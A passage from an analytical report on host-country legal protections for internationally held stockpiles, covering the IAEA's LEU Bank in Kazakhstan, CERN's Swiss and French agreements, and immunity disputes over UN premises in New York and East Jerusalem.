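The bank's operator is a Kazakh company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which has handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Kazakhstan must ensure that the IAEA always has a licensed operator with qualified staff, and if the company closes or fails to do its job, the state must see that somebody does the work. The IAEA's description of the bank on the day of signing, "operated by Kazakhstan", is therefore closer to the agreement than NS Energy's report that the IAEA would fully manage and operate it.

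Article XVII deals with a takeover of the operator, one of the larger gaps in the General Convention. Both sides must agree in advance to any proposed change to the operator or its site that might affect the bank, expressly including changes to the operator's organisation and resources. Kazakhstan must also tell the IAEA promptly about any new law, regulation or licence condition that could affect the uranium. If the government split up the company or cut the store's budget, the IAEA could object to the change itself without having to prove that it amounted to interference with property.

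The clause offers less protection here than it would with a private warehouse owner, because Ulba belongs to state-controlled Kazatomprom and the government could direct it without changing the operator. The immunities in Article X cover IAEA officials, visiting UN officials and experts on mission. The workers who know how to lift and connect a cylinder are mostly local employees of a Kazakh company. A minister could order them to load a truck, and the agreement would give them no personal protection if they refused.

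### Getting the uranium out

The "official use" wording of the General Convention leaves a host some room to ban exports from a stockpile. The IAEA agreement removes most of that room. It exempts all IAEA property that the agency exports under the agreement from customs duties and export prohibitions. It also counts export, preparation for shipment and relocation of the whole bank among the bank's normal operations. Kazakhstan may not hinder the movement of IAEA property for those operations and must complete the paperwork as quickly as possible. The agency may use the country's railways at rates no higher than the lowest comparable rates for the Kazakh state administration.

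Free movement is subject to two conditions. The IAEA must send Kazakhstan a list of the goods, in Russian and with customs codes, at least 90 days before exporting them, and details of the transport and border crossing at least 30 days before. It must also follow the rules on nuclear safety and security. Both conditions are sensible for radioactive cargo, but they mean that the agency could not pull its uranium out quickly if it began to distrust the host. The government would have three months' warning, and a regulator could raise a safety objection at any point in that time. Because the objection might be genuine, IAEA officials in Vienna would find it hard to judge.

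Kazakhstan has no ocean coast, so a train carrying the cylinders to a seaport normally has to cross another country. In June 2015, before any uranium arrived, the IAEA's board approved a transit agreement with Russia on the same day as the agreement with Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, the transit agreement covers transport through Russian territory both to and from the bank. China later signed a similar agreement, also covering both directions, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank*.

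The agency has transit rights through both Russia and China, so if one closed its border, the cylinders could in principle leave through the other. The agency also obtained these rights while it could still have put its uranium somewhere else, as Raymond Vernon's account of the obsolescing bargain implies it should. But the rights begin at the border, and Kazakhstan controls the railway up to that point. The agreements would help the agency remove its stock if Kazakhstan asked it to leave or was falling into disorder. They would do little if Kazakhstan were determined to keep the uranium, unless Russia or China put pressure on it.

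### Arbitration and the ten-year term

If the IAEA and Kazakhstan can't settle a dispute by negotiation, it goes to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The director general appoints one and Kazakhstan another. Once one side has named its arbitrator, the other has six months to name its own. Those two arbitrators then have six months to choose a third, who presides. If either deadline passes without an appointment, either party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make it.

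A host that wanted to delay could use up a year before the tribunal was complete, and the hearings would come after that. The IAEA agreement sets no deadline for the decision and does not provide for an emergency order to preserve the status quo in the meantime. This procedure would be adequate for a billing dispute, but if uranium were already being removed from the site, it would mainly establish who was in the wrong and perhaps how much was owed. Kazakhstan does accept responsibility for the acts of its officials and of the operator, including the associated costs, so the agency would have a good claim to compensation.

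The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically for ten more, unless one side gives written notice at least a year before the term ends. Neither has to give a reason. The first term ends on 31 January 2027, so the deadline for notice was 31 January 2026. Notice would go through diplomatic channels and need not be public, but neither side has announced any. *Tokayev, IAEA Chief Deepen Nuclear Cooperation Amid Kazakhstan's Atomic Energy Push*, in The Astana Times, reports that the head of the IAEA visited Kazakhstan in May 2026 and that the agency and the country's atomic energy authority signed a cooperation roadmap that runs to 2036. The roadmap does not renew the bank agreement, but Kazakhstan would have been unlikely to sign it if it had just given notice. The agreement will very likely continue until January 2037.

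The two sides can also end the agreement at any time by written consent, or one can end it with a year's notice on the grounds that the other has committed a substantial breach. If the accused side disputes the breach, the question goes to arbitration, but nothing in the article pauses the notice period during arbitration. Appointing the arbitrators can itself take a year, so the agreement might lapse before they rule on the alleged breach.

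The uranium would still have some protection after that day. Rules for winding up the bank stay in force, and both sides must cooperate in closing it quickly. Kazakhstan also belongs to a treaty among IAEA members on the agency's privileges and immunities, which doesn't depend on the bank. The IAEA would still own the stock and would need somewhere to put it.

Who pays for moving it depends on why it has to move:

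| Reason for the move | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan asks for another site inside the country | Kazakhstan |
| The IAEA asks for another site inside the country | IAEA |
| The agreement expires, or both sides agree to end it | IAEA |
| Kazakhstan ends it because of a breach by the IAEA | IAEA |
| The IAEA ends it because of a breach by Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

A host that no longer wants the bank therefore does best to wait until a term ends and decline to renew, which breaks no promise and leaves the agency to pay the bill. This probably benefits the uranium's owner too, because a government with a cheap and lawful way to get rid of a stockpile has less reason to start a dispute over it. The option to decline renewal does not help a government that wants the uranium to stay.

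### The reserve that Russia owns

Russia set up a different kind of reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, and finished filling it in December 2010, nine years before the bank in Kazakhstan opened. It holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 80 tonnes of uranium, slightly less than in the LEU Bank. Russian officials described it as enough for two loads of fuel for a large reactor, and it was worth about $300 million in early 2011. IAEA inspectors apply safeguards there to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

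Russia owns the Angarsk uranium while it is in storage. A country that has lost its supply for political reasons applies to the IAEA, and the director general decides whether it qualifies. The country must, for instance, have a safeguards agreement covering the uranium and no open question before the board about its compliance. The director general can then call for a delivery without approval from the board or Russia. Khlopkov, in Yudin's volume, considers this one of the key elements of the scheme, because the board may include the same governments that cut off the applicant. Russia has to issue the export licences in good time and carry the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where it becomes the IAEA's property and passes almost immediately to the customer. The agency insisted on taking ownership this late because it did not want to be liable for a nuclear accident on the way.

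The IAEA therefore has a promise of delivery from Russia, but owns no uranium there until a shipment reaches the port. If Russia refused to deliver, it would break that promise but would be keeping its own uranium, so an immunity clause would have nothing to protect. At Oskemen the agency accepted more of the burdens of ownership, and in return, a host that kept the uranium would be taking the agency's property. Other governments would recognise that more easily than a late delivery, for which there can be many excuses.

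The difference may matter less to a customer, because in either case the fuel reaches it only if the government in charge of the territory lets the train leave.

### Whether Kazakhstan would want the uranium

Kazakhstan is not known to have interfered with the bank. It has also had little reason to.

Kazakhstan produces about 40 percent of the world's uranium, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakh Uranium for Asia* (2026), but it is not known to have an enrichment plant of its own. In 2007 it joined Russia in founding an enrichment centre at Angarsk. Its 10 percent share entitled it to a modest guaranteed amount of enrichment each year, but the founding agreement barred Russia from passing on the technology. The LEU Bank contains about 4.5 tonnes of uranium-235, but at a concentration of less than 5 percent, it can't be used in a bomb unless someone enriches it much further. The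 consultants of 1946 hoped to keep stocks in this sort of condition.

Kazakhstan has not needed the stock for electricity either, as it had no power reactors in operation when the bank opened. It could have sold the uranium or had Ulba make it into fuel for export. But the uranium cost the agency less than $150 million, the amount of the donations that paid for everything, including the purchase. Doing so would have risked contracts worth far more with power companies across Asia, which have to trust Kazakhstan to deliver uranium for decades.

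The bank brings in almost no income that the IAEA could threaten to withdraw. The agency pays one euro a year for storage, while Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and staff, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. Kazakhstan mainly gains a reputation as a safe place for other people's nuclear material. When the agreement was signed in 2015, it offered to store Iranian uranium at the bank, and in 2026 negotiators were again discussing Kazakhstan as a custodian for Iran's stockpile, as RFE/RL reported in *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center Of A Nuclear Deal*. The present agreement wouldn't cover that, because the store may hold only uranium that the IAEA owns, enriched to no more than 4.95 percent. The store also has hardly any space left. A government that hopes for this role has a strong reason to leave the IAEA's stockpile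 alone, whatever its treaty obligations.

So the lack of trouble at Oskemen is weak evidence that immunity restrains anyone. Kazakhstan also volunteered, two decades after it began giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, so it is a clear case of the selection problem. The bank is better evidence of what a willing host will sign. Kazakhstan accepted foreign ownership, a ban on requisition, the agency's own surveillance equipment, a say for the agency over changes to a state company, and a duty to let the stock leave. It did not give up regulatory control, emergency entry or command of the guards, and it's doubtful that any government would.

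Kazakhstan's temptation to take the bank's uranium could grow during the next ten-year term or the one after it. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan updates on nuclear energy, uranium plans* reports that the country has chosen Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, to lead the construction of a power station near Lake Balkhash. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced a national uranium reserve large enough to supply the country's planned reactors for more than a century. But ordinary modern reactors need enriched uranium, and Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. If a dispute cut it off from foreign enrichment, the nearest usable material would be in the IAEA's cylinders, next to a factory that already works with reactor fuel.

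Even then the government would have a lawful alternative. Kazakhstan is a member of the IAEA with a safeguards agreement in force, and the host-country agreement does not exclude it from the bank's customers. If a supplier cut it off for political reasons, Kazakhstan could apply to buy the uranium like any other member. A host that can buy from a stockpile in an emergency has less reason to seize it, at least if it expects the IAEA to approve the request.

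## CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France, and protection from courts

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has operated under a host-country agreement since 1955, much longer than the LEU Bank has had its treaty with Kazakhstan. Its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France, so it depends on two host countries. A Swiss court has ruled on the extent of its immunity.

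### One site under two legal systems

Twelve European governments founded CERN by a convention signed in 1953, because none of them could easily pay for large accelerators alone. The convention limits CERN to pure research, rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN began on 40 hectares of Swiss land at Meyrin, next to the French border. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) is CERN's host-country agreement with Switzerland.

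By the 1960s the physicists wanted bigger machines, and the only room for them was in France. The French government leased CERN another 40 hectares under a 1965 agreement, which Monteil (1966), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, presented to the French Senate. The next accelerator, in a tunnel about 40 metres underground, needed far more land, with 411 hectares in France and about 70 in Switzerland. France and CERN revised their agreement in 1972 to accommodate it. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the Senate that the old text had covered only the leased plot, while the new one gave CERN a legal status throughout France. By then France was providing about four-fifths of the land, although Fabius (2014), in *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord*, still placed most of CERN's installations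 in Switzerland.

Each host agreement binds CERN and only one government, so the two governments needed a separate treaty for the site they share, the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). Each country's law applies on its own part of the site, subject to CERN's immunities, and its officials normally act only there. An annex makes an exception for urgent police work. For example, if someone steals equipment from a building in the Swiss part and runs into the French part, Swiss police may follow, arrest the thief and recover the goods. They must then hand both over to French officers, and they may use their weapons only in self-defence.

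Along part of the border, CERN also may not build anything above ground within 10 metres on the French side or 2 metres on the Swiss side, unless both governments agree to an exception. The rule doesn't apply to tunnels. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, runs under both countries in a 27-kilometre ring.

CERN's equipment and staff increasingly travelled to its other member states, where neither host agreement applied. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities of the European Organisation* (2007) is the British edition of a treaty of 18 March 2004 that offers similar protection in every member state that joins it. If the treaty conflicts with a host agreement, the host agreement prevails.

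### Premises, property and the protocol's exceptions

The Swiss agreement protects CERN in much the same terms as the General Convention protects the UN. No Swiss official may enter its premises without the express consent of the director-general or an authorised representative. Its property, wherever it is and whoever holds it, is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other seizure or interference by a public authority. According to Monteil, the French agreement of 1965 also named search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation.

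CERN's inviolable area is smaller than its site. In its *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973), CERN accepted a Swiss proposal that inviolability should cover only its premises, enclosed land and underground installations. The revised French agreement has the same limit. Police could therefore walk across an unfenced CERN field without CERN's permission, but they couldn't take a magnet lying there, because CERN's property is immune wherever it is.

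CERN's governing council can waive the organization's immunity from lawsuits in Switzerland. The paragraph on property has no waiver clause, so after a waiver a claimant could presumably win a judgment but not seize the equipment. The protocol, written almost fifty years later, lets the council waive either immunity and adds several exceptions.

| | Swiss agreement, 1955 | Protocol, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
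| Entry in a fire or other disaster | Express consent required | Consent may be presumed if there is no practicable way to ask |
| Claims over accidents with CERN's vehicles | No exception to immunity | Courts may hear them |
| Counter-claims when CERN sues | No exception to immunity | Courts may hear them if directly related |
| Enforcement of certain arbitration awards | No exception to immunity | Courts may hear the request |
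| Search of property | Expressly forbidden | Not named; only "any other form of seizure or interference" |
| CERN's goods in someone else's hands | Expressly covered | Covered "wherever located" |

The exception for arbitration awards may not let a creditor seize CERN's property. It removes CERN's immunity from legal process, so a contractor with an award can ask a court to enforce it. But the immunity of property is in a separate paragraph, whose exceptions cover waiver, the investigation or prevention of road accidents, and deductions from the salary of an official in debt, but not arbitration awards. A contractor would argue that a right to enforcement is worthless if no property can be seized, and CERN could answer that the drafters would have listed arbitration awards there if they had wanted to include them.

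None of these exceptions would help a government that wanted an accelerator or a computer for itself. The clauses on national security would be more likely to help.

### What the hosts kept for their own security

Article 26 of the Swiss agreement preserves the right of the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, to take all useful precautions in the interest of Swiss security. If the government thinks it must use this right, it has to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit so that they can agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. CERN must also cooperate to prevent its activities from harming Swiss security.

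Article XXII of the French agreement likewise preserves France's right to take useful measures for its security and requires CERN to cooperate. Taittinger's short summary mentions no duty on France to consult CERN, but it could easily have omitted one.

These reservations go further than the emergency exception in Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA, which lets officials into the store but leaves the ban on requisition in place. "Nothing in the agreement" includes the articles on premises and property, so on its face Article 26 could justify entering a building, switching off a machine or locking it up. The government also decides for itself when its security is at stake. Dikker Hupkes read a similar article in a Dutch agreement as making no exception to inviolability. CERN's lawyers would no doubt argue the same, but that reading goes against the plain wording.

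Article 26 has limits, because a precaution must guard against some harm. If Switzerland took CERN's computers to run its own programs, it would have trouble calling that a precaution, and CERN could take the dispute to a three-member tribunal. The French phrase, "useful measures", is slightly broader. In either country, a minister could more easily defend freezing the equipment than using it, for example by claiming that a hostile power was about to get hold of it. Louis Henkin, who thought that governments look for a legal excuse before they break a treaty, would expect a host to start with such a claim.

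Governments kept the clause after half a century of cooperation. Article 15 of the protocol preserves the right of every state that joins to take security precautions, and it also allows measures to maintain public order.

### Inspectors, export permits and firefighters

Two later agreements deal with the dangers of an accelerator, whose particle beams produce radiation and make some of the equipment around them radioactive. France and Switzerland used to supervise this under separate treaties with CERN, so the same machine was subject to two sets of rules. CERN (2010) asked its council to approve a single agreement among the three parties, and they signed it that November. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010) has been in force since September 2011.

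CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss regulators certify that these give protection equivalent to their national rules. The three sides meet at least twice a year and agree on the dates and subjects of the regulators' visits. They can arrange extra visits if needed. After each visit, the regulators send a letter, and CERN must respond to their observations and requests. No article lets the regulators take over any equipment.

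Article 10 repeats that the hosts keep their security rights, and adds that their security measures may include asking CERN to suspend the operation of its facilities. Under the article, they can only "request" this, but if a CERN director refused, the hosts could still invoke Articles 26 and XXII.

The rules on transport could matter more in a seizure. The 2010 agreement classifies equipment made radioactive by the beams as radioactive material, and CERN needs a permit from the national authorities to import or export it. A host that wanted to keep such equipment in the country could withhold the permit. CERN may move the equipment freely within its site, as long as it doesn't use public roads.

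Switzerland, France and CERN covered fires and accidents in the *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), published by the United Nations. French and Swiss emergency services may enter CERN without being asked when a serious accident, a fire or something similar needs immediate action and endangers people or the security of a host state. The agreement presumes the director-general's consent, but CERN must be told of the operation without delay. This rule is a little stricter than the one at Oskemen, where a threatened danger is enough, because at CERN the event must already have occurred.

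CERN normally commands the emergency operation. A host takes over if it considers that the emergency endangers its security, and it can also take over for another reason if it immediately tells CERN what that reason is. In practice, a host can therefore take command whenever it wants. The host must consult CERN about its methods and consider the possible damage to the installations. The agreement gives the host no right to keep anything after the emergency ends.

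### A tunnel, a power station and a fuel bill

In 1983 CERN hired Groupement Fougerolle, a consortium of five companies, to dig a circular tunnel under both countries for a new collider. Under the contract, disputes went to ad hoc arbitration, in which the parties set up a panel for a single case. The consortium began arbitration in 1986 and asked for another 430 million Swiss francs. At the end of 1991 the arbitrators awarded it 45 million for the cost of speeding up the work. The consortium then asked Switzerland's highest court to annul the award, and CERN replied that it had absolute immunity from legal process in national courts.

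In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* (1992), the Swiss Federal Tribunal agreed with CERN and refused to hear the appeal. It reasoned that an international organisation, unlike a state, doesn't have immunity merely because it exists, and must show a legal instrument that grants it. Article 6 of CERN's agreement with Switzerland granted that immunity, and the judges held that it was absolute. Many courts let people sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, though not over its acts of government, and a construction contract would normally count as commercial. The judges held that this distinction doesn't apply to international organisations, so CERN's functional immunity gave it more protection than a foreign state might have had.

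The court regarded this immunity as balanced by CERN's duty, under Article 24 of the Swiss agreement, to provide a suitable way of settling disputes over its contracts. Archives contestataires quotes a similar duty in Article XIX of the French agreement. Fougerolle went to arbitration and won about a tenth of what it had asked for, but could not get a Swiss court to review the result. The later protocol is more demanding. It requires an arbitration clause in CERN's written contracts, except those with its own officials, and a procedure that is timely, fair, impartial and binding.

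American law gives some organisations less protection. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen from Gujarat, India, sued the World Bank's private-sector lender in Washington over a coal-fired power station it had financed with a $450 million loan. They said the plant had polluted their air, land and water. The lender relied on a 1945 American statute that gives international organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but Congress later allowed suits over their commercial activities. The Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the organisations' immunity had shrunk along with governments' immunity.

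The ruling allowed a founding treaty to grant more immunity, and the court gave the UN as an example. The ruling also did little to help the villagers. The lower courts found that their case was based on events in India rather than commercial activity in the United States, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

A separate clause of the 1945 statute protects organisations' property from search and confiscation, and *Jam* did not affect it. But the president can withdraw any of these immunities by executive order, so a body that kept a stockpile in the United States and relied on the statute alone could lose that protection at any time.

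Even when immunity is upheld, a claimant may be able to freeze property for some time. The Supreme group of companies had supplied fuel for NATO's mission in Afghanistan and claimed that SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, still owed it money. In April 2016 a Dutch court allowed Supreme to attach, or freeze, funds in an escrow account in Belgium. A 1952 treaty on NATO's headquarters forbids such attachments, with narrow exceptions, and SHAPE asked the court to lift the freeze. The court lifted it in June 2017, after fourteen months. Supreme appealed, and *Supreme v. SHAPE* continued until the Dutch Supreme Court ruled for SHAPE in December 2021.

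Supreme also argued in its separate lawsuit over the debt that it had no other adequate way to get a hearing. European judges take that argument seriously. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* that whether a claimant has a reasonable alternative to the courts matters in deciding on immunity. SHAPE lost on immunity at first but won on appeal. Judges have less reason to hesitate over granting immunity to an organisation that offers proper arbitration, as CERN did.

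A fourteen-month freeze does limited damage to a bank balance, but it would do more damage to a fuel reserve needed that winter or to computer chips that lose value every month.

None of these claimants ultimately got what it wanted from a national court, although the sums were large and at least some of the grievances were plausible. Immunity regularly stops private claimants because judges apply it, and judges can turn away a contractor with little consequence for their own government. Neither Switzerland nor the Netherlands wanted the disputed money for itself, so the rulings are weak evidence of what would happen if a host government tried to take an organization's assets.

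### Whether a host would want half an accelerator

There is no sign that Switzerland or France has ever tried to seize CERN's equipment, or has had much reason to. Both are members, they receive the published results like everyone else, and the accelerators are expensive to run and of little use for anything except physics. According to Pintat's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2015), France paid a little over €140 million towards CERN in 2014, about 15 percent of the budget. If France had seized the laboratory, it would probably have lost the 85 percent that the other members paid.

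The hosts have also quarrelled with CERN over smaller things. In 1983 the French tax office told CERN's pension fund that it needn't pay registration duties on property it bought in France. The office withdrew this exemption in 1991, but CERN maintained that France couldn't do so on its own, and 16 of 17 purchases between 1984 and 2008 escaped the duties. France then demanded €1.2 million on two buildings in Paris. Under a settlement signed in 2013, CERN paid, France contributed money to cover the cost, and future purchases of official premises became exempt. Fabius, the foreign minister who sent the agreement to the Senate, described the quarrel as an irritant that was damaging France's position within CERN and its credibility as a host to other organisations. This is the concern for reputation that Andrew Guzman's theory predicts. The settlement also cost France little compared with its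 existing payments to CERN, which were more than a hundred times as much every year.

If France or Switzerland seized the part of the collider on its own territory, it could stop the machine but couldn't run it alone, because the beams pass through both countries. A seizure would also directly harm the other host state, which has its own officials on the site. This gives CERN some of the reciprocity that an international body usually lacks.

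CERN's computers have much less of this protection. CERN has a data centre at Meyrin in Switzerland and another, opened in 2024, at Prévessin in France, and each government could run the centre on its own side without the other centre. If CERN came to distrust one host, it might try to move equipment across the border inside the site. But in letters exchanged with France in 1973, the Swiss Federal Council agreed that the authorities of both countries would control the passage between the two parts, so the distrusted host would have officials at the crossing. Dividing a stock of chips between two countries would reduce what either could take, much as the consultants of 1946 hoped to do by spreading atomic plants around the world. But the division would hinder a host from using its share only if the chips on one side needed something from the other side to work.

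## United Nations premises: where immunity held and where it failed

Swiss and Dutch judges upheld immunity for CERN and NATO against claims by private companies. Some cases involving UN premises were harder, because whoever controlled the territory acted against the UN or its guests. Legal protections held in one of these cases and failed in the others, but none of the failures involved a government that had willingly accepted a stockpile on its soil and still wanted it there.

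| Case | Who controlled the place | Had it agreed to the UN's presence? | What it acted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1988 | The United States, on its own territory | Yes, and it still wanted the UN there | The office of a delegation that the UN had invited |
| East Jerusalem, 2025–26 | Israel, in territory that the International Court of Justice treats as occupied | Yes in 1967, but it has since withdrawn its agreement | Land, buildings and equipment |
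| Yemen, 2026 | The Houthis, an armed movement that few governments recognise | It let UN offices operate, but is not a party to the General Convention | Telecommunications equipment, vehicles and fuel |
| Northern Mali, 2023 | Mali's military government, on its own territory, with rebels holding part of the north | Yes in 2013, until it asked the UN to leave | The removal of peacekeepers' equipment |

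### The Palestinian mission in New York

The UN has its headquarters in New York under a 1947 agreement with the United States. The agreement forbids American authorities to obstruct people the UN has invited there on official business. In 1974 the General Assembly made the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) an observer, and the PLO then kept a mission in Manhattan. Because the mission's building was outside the UN site and therefore not inviolable, the mission depended on the UN's right to receive its guests.

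Congress regarded the PLO as a terrorist organisation and in December 1987 made it illegal for the PLO to keep an office in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The State Department thought that closing the mission would breach the Headquarters Agreement, but the attorney general, Edwin Meese, concluded that the statute left no choice. When the statute took effect in March 1988, the Justice Department asked a federal court in New York to order the mission closed. The government had no interest in the building or its contents.

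The UN sought arbitration, as the Headquarters Agreement provided. The United States declined, and in April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States was obliged to take part. An American judge, Edmund Palmieri, settled the matter in *United States v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (1988), ruling that the statute did not apply to the mission. American courts let a later statute override an earlier treaty only if Congress clearly meant it to, and this statute mentioned neither the mission nor the Headquarters Agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

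The case is a good example of the restraint that Henkin and the Chayeses described. Government lawyers disagreed with one another about the treaty, and Judge Palmieri looked for a reading of the statute that let the country keep its promise. But the protection was thin, because on his reasoning Congress could have closed the mission by saying plainly that it meant to override the agreement. A sceptic would add that the government gave up very little when it lost the case.

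A host country that controls the border can also make an office much less useful by refusing people entry, without sending police to the premises. In November 1988 the US State Department refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the General Assembly, and the Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. In 2026 the United States barred the Palestinian delegation from the Assembly's 81st session, a decision that 152 countries rejected, according to WAFA's *152 countries reject US decision to bar Palestinian delegation* (2026).

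### The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion

In October 2024 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed two laws to end the operations of UNRWA, the UN agency that has provided schools, clinics and relief to Palestinian refugees since 1950. Israel alleged that some of the agency's employees had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had to the UN in the Palestinian territories.

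The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on 22 October 2025. Its summary, *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), records a vote of ten to one that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises and the immunity of UN property. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde voted against. The judges noted that they had not been asked to decide whether Israel had broken the law. Israel rejected the opinion.

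The Court first had to decide whether the UN's immunities applied in East Jerusalem, the rest of the West Bank and Gaza. The UN Charter grants them "in the territory of each of its Members", and the Court does not regard these areas as Israel's territory. It held that the phrase describes where states ordinarily exercise jurisdiction and does not limit the immunities to that territory. A state that occupies and controls land must respect the UN's immunities there.

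The Court then distinguished Israel's own territory, where UN agencies need Israel's consent to be present, from occupied territory, where Israel has no sovereignty and cannot decide alone, in the same way, whether they can be there. A stockpile would normally be on the host's own territory, so its owner could not rely on the rule for occupied territory if the host withdrew its consent.

The judges also held that the immunities do not lapse in wartime. All parties to the fighting must respect UN premises and not interfere with UN property. Military damage to either "may amount to" a breach, wording that Völkerrechtsblog criticises as too cautious. Many governments had told the Court in writing that military necessity does not limit the UN's immunities, and none argued the opposite.

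Fighting can also leave it unclear whether a building still counts as UN premises. For UNRWA's 400 schools and more than 65 clinics, the Court asked whether the work done there is part of the agency's mandate. If the UN may have lost control of a site during a conflict, the UN determines whether the site remains its premises. States must give that determination the greatest weight, and it creates a presumption that "may only be set aside for the most compelling reasons". Völkerrechtsblog notes that the Court gave no examples of such reasons.

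This presumption would help a stockpile's owner because it stops a host from forcing the staff out and then declaring the warehouse abandoned. But the Court was considering the UN, and said its finding did not affect the immunities of other international organisations. A new custodian would be wise to write the same rule into its host-country agreement, and to have its founding treaty list storage among the custodian's functions.

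Two participants in the case argued that security concerns and doubts about UNRWA's neutrality could justify limits on its immunities. The Court replied that the UN has a duty to deal with abuse, but that a member must raise its complaints through the existing procedures and has "no right unilaterally to revoke" the immunities. Switzerland and France reserved a broad right to take security measures in their agreements with CERN, but the General Convention's articles on premises and property contain no such reservation, and the Court declined to add one.

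### UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem

Israel joined the General Convention in 1949 without reservations and, according to UNRWA (2025), enacted its provisions in domestic law. In 1967, its army captured East Jerusalem, where UNRWA already had its headquarters. Israel then made an agreement with the agency, which it now regards as terminated. *Israel begins demolitions at UNRWA headquarters in east Jerusalem* (Yefimovich and Rouveyrolles-Bazire, 2026) reports that the site was once an Ottoman prison and that the Jordanian government later transferred it to UNRWA.

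Israel says that it is removing an organisation that has sheltered Hamas, while UNRWA's director for the West Bank, Roland Friedrich, believes that Israel wants the land for settlements. A review led by Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, found some problems with UNRWA's neutrality but said that Israel had not produced conclusive evidence for its main allegation. UNRWA dismissed nine employees after an internal investigation. Jerusalem Story's *Israel Gets Ever Closer to Eliminating UNRWA* reports that in June 2026 an American inspector general said that 101 current and former UN staff had taken part in the attack or had ties to Hamas's military wing. Israel may have both motives, and either would make the government want UNRWA gone more than it wants the agency's goodwill.

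In January 2025, Israel ordered UNRWA to leave all its premises in East Jerusalem within days. On 8 December, less than seven weeks after the Court's opinion, police and city officials forced their way into UNRWA's empty East Jerusalem compound with trucks and forklifts. They cut communications, took furniture and computer equipment, and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one, according to the agency's head in UN News' *UN strongly condemns Israel’s unauthorised entry of UNRWA compound in East Jerusalem* (2025). Officials cited unpaid municipal taxes, according to IMEMC, a Palestinian news service. UNRWA replied that it was immune. Its tax exemption does not cover charges for public utilities, so part of the bill may have been open to argument, but even a valid debt would not have justified the entry or the removal of property.

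Three weeks later the Knesset supplied a more direct legal basis. By 59 votes to 7, it barred electricity and water companies from serving properties registered to UNRWA and let the state take possession of certain land that the agency had used. According to the explanatory notes in the Knesset's *Approved in final readings* (2025), the amendment was introduced because the earlier law banned official contact with the agency but, in the prevailing legal view, did not require anyone to cut off essential services. As in New York, lawyers had read an unclear statute narrowly, and the Knesset responded by clarifying it.

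On 20 January 2026 Israeli forces entered the compound soon after 7 a.m., ejected the private guards and confiscated devices. Bulldozers then began knocking down buildings.

Israel's Foreign Ministry defended the demolition by saying that the state owned the compound and that no UN staff or activity remained there. In a fuller statement quoted by Israel National News, it added that UNRWA had stopped operating at the site even before the January 2025 legislation. It concluded that the compound had no immunity. Friedrich replied for the UN that the site remained protected "regardless of whether it is currently in use".

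The argument about ownership is weak, because the General Convention protects premises according to who uses them. For the same reason, the compound's vacancy is a more serious argument. But Israel had ordered the agency out, and by Jerusalem Story's account the staff left after months of harassment and an arson attack. If a host could end inviolability by making a site unusable, the rule would protect very little. The UN had also stated repeatedly that the compound was still its premises. Under the Court's opinion, Israel had to accept that unless it had compelling reasons not to. The Court framed this presumption for armed conflict, so Israel could dispute whether it applied to an office in Jerusalem, but the reasoning behind it seems to fit.

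The vacancy argument also does not cover the equipment. UN property is immune "wherever located", so the computers that police took in December would have remained immune even if the building had lost its protection.

Secretary-General António Guterres had already written to Israel's prime minister on 8 January to demand the return of seized property. *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court* (Nichols, 2026) reported his warning that he could take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Israeli officials dismissed the warning, and the demolition began twelve days after the letter. Jordan and Saudi Arabia condemned it. In May the Israeli cabinet approved a military museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister on the site, according to *Israel to establish defence offices in former UNRWA compound* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

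Israel then moved against a site the UN was still using. It could not claim this time that UN activity had ceased, but this made no visible difference to the outcome. UNRWA had trained young Palestinians at its Kalandia centre since 1953, and about 350 were enrolled there in 2026. The centre had run on a generator since Israel cut its power in January. On 25 August Israeli forces entered while about 20 staff were present, let them leave and began work on the premises. New Vision's *UN chief condemns Israeli takeover of UN training center in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports that Guterres demanded that Israel hand the centre back. The city was already spending more than 40 million shekels on converting the site, including a boys' high school due to open within days, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kafr Akab UNRWA complex to be renovated into new educational, community center*.

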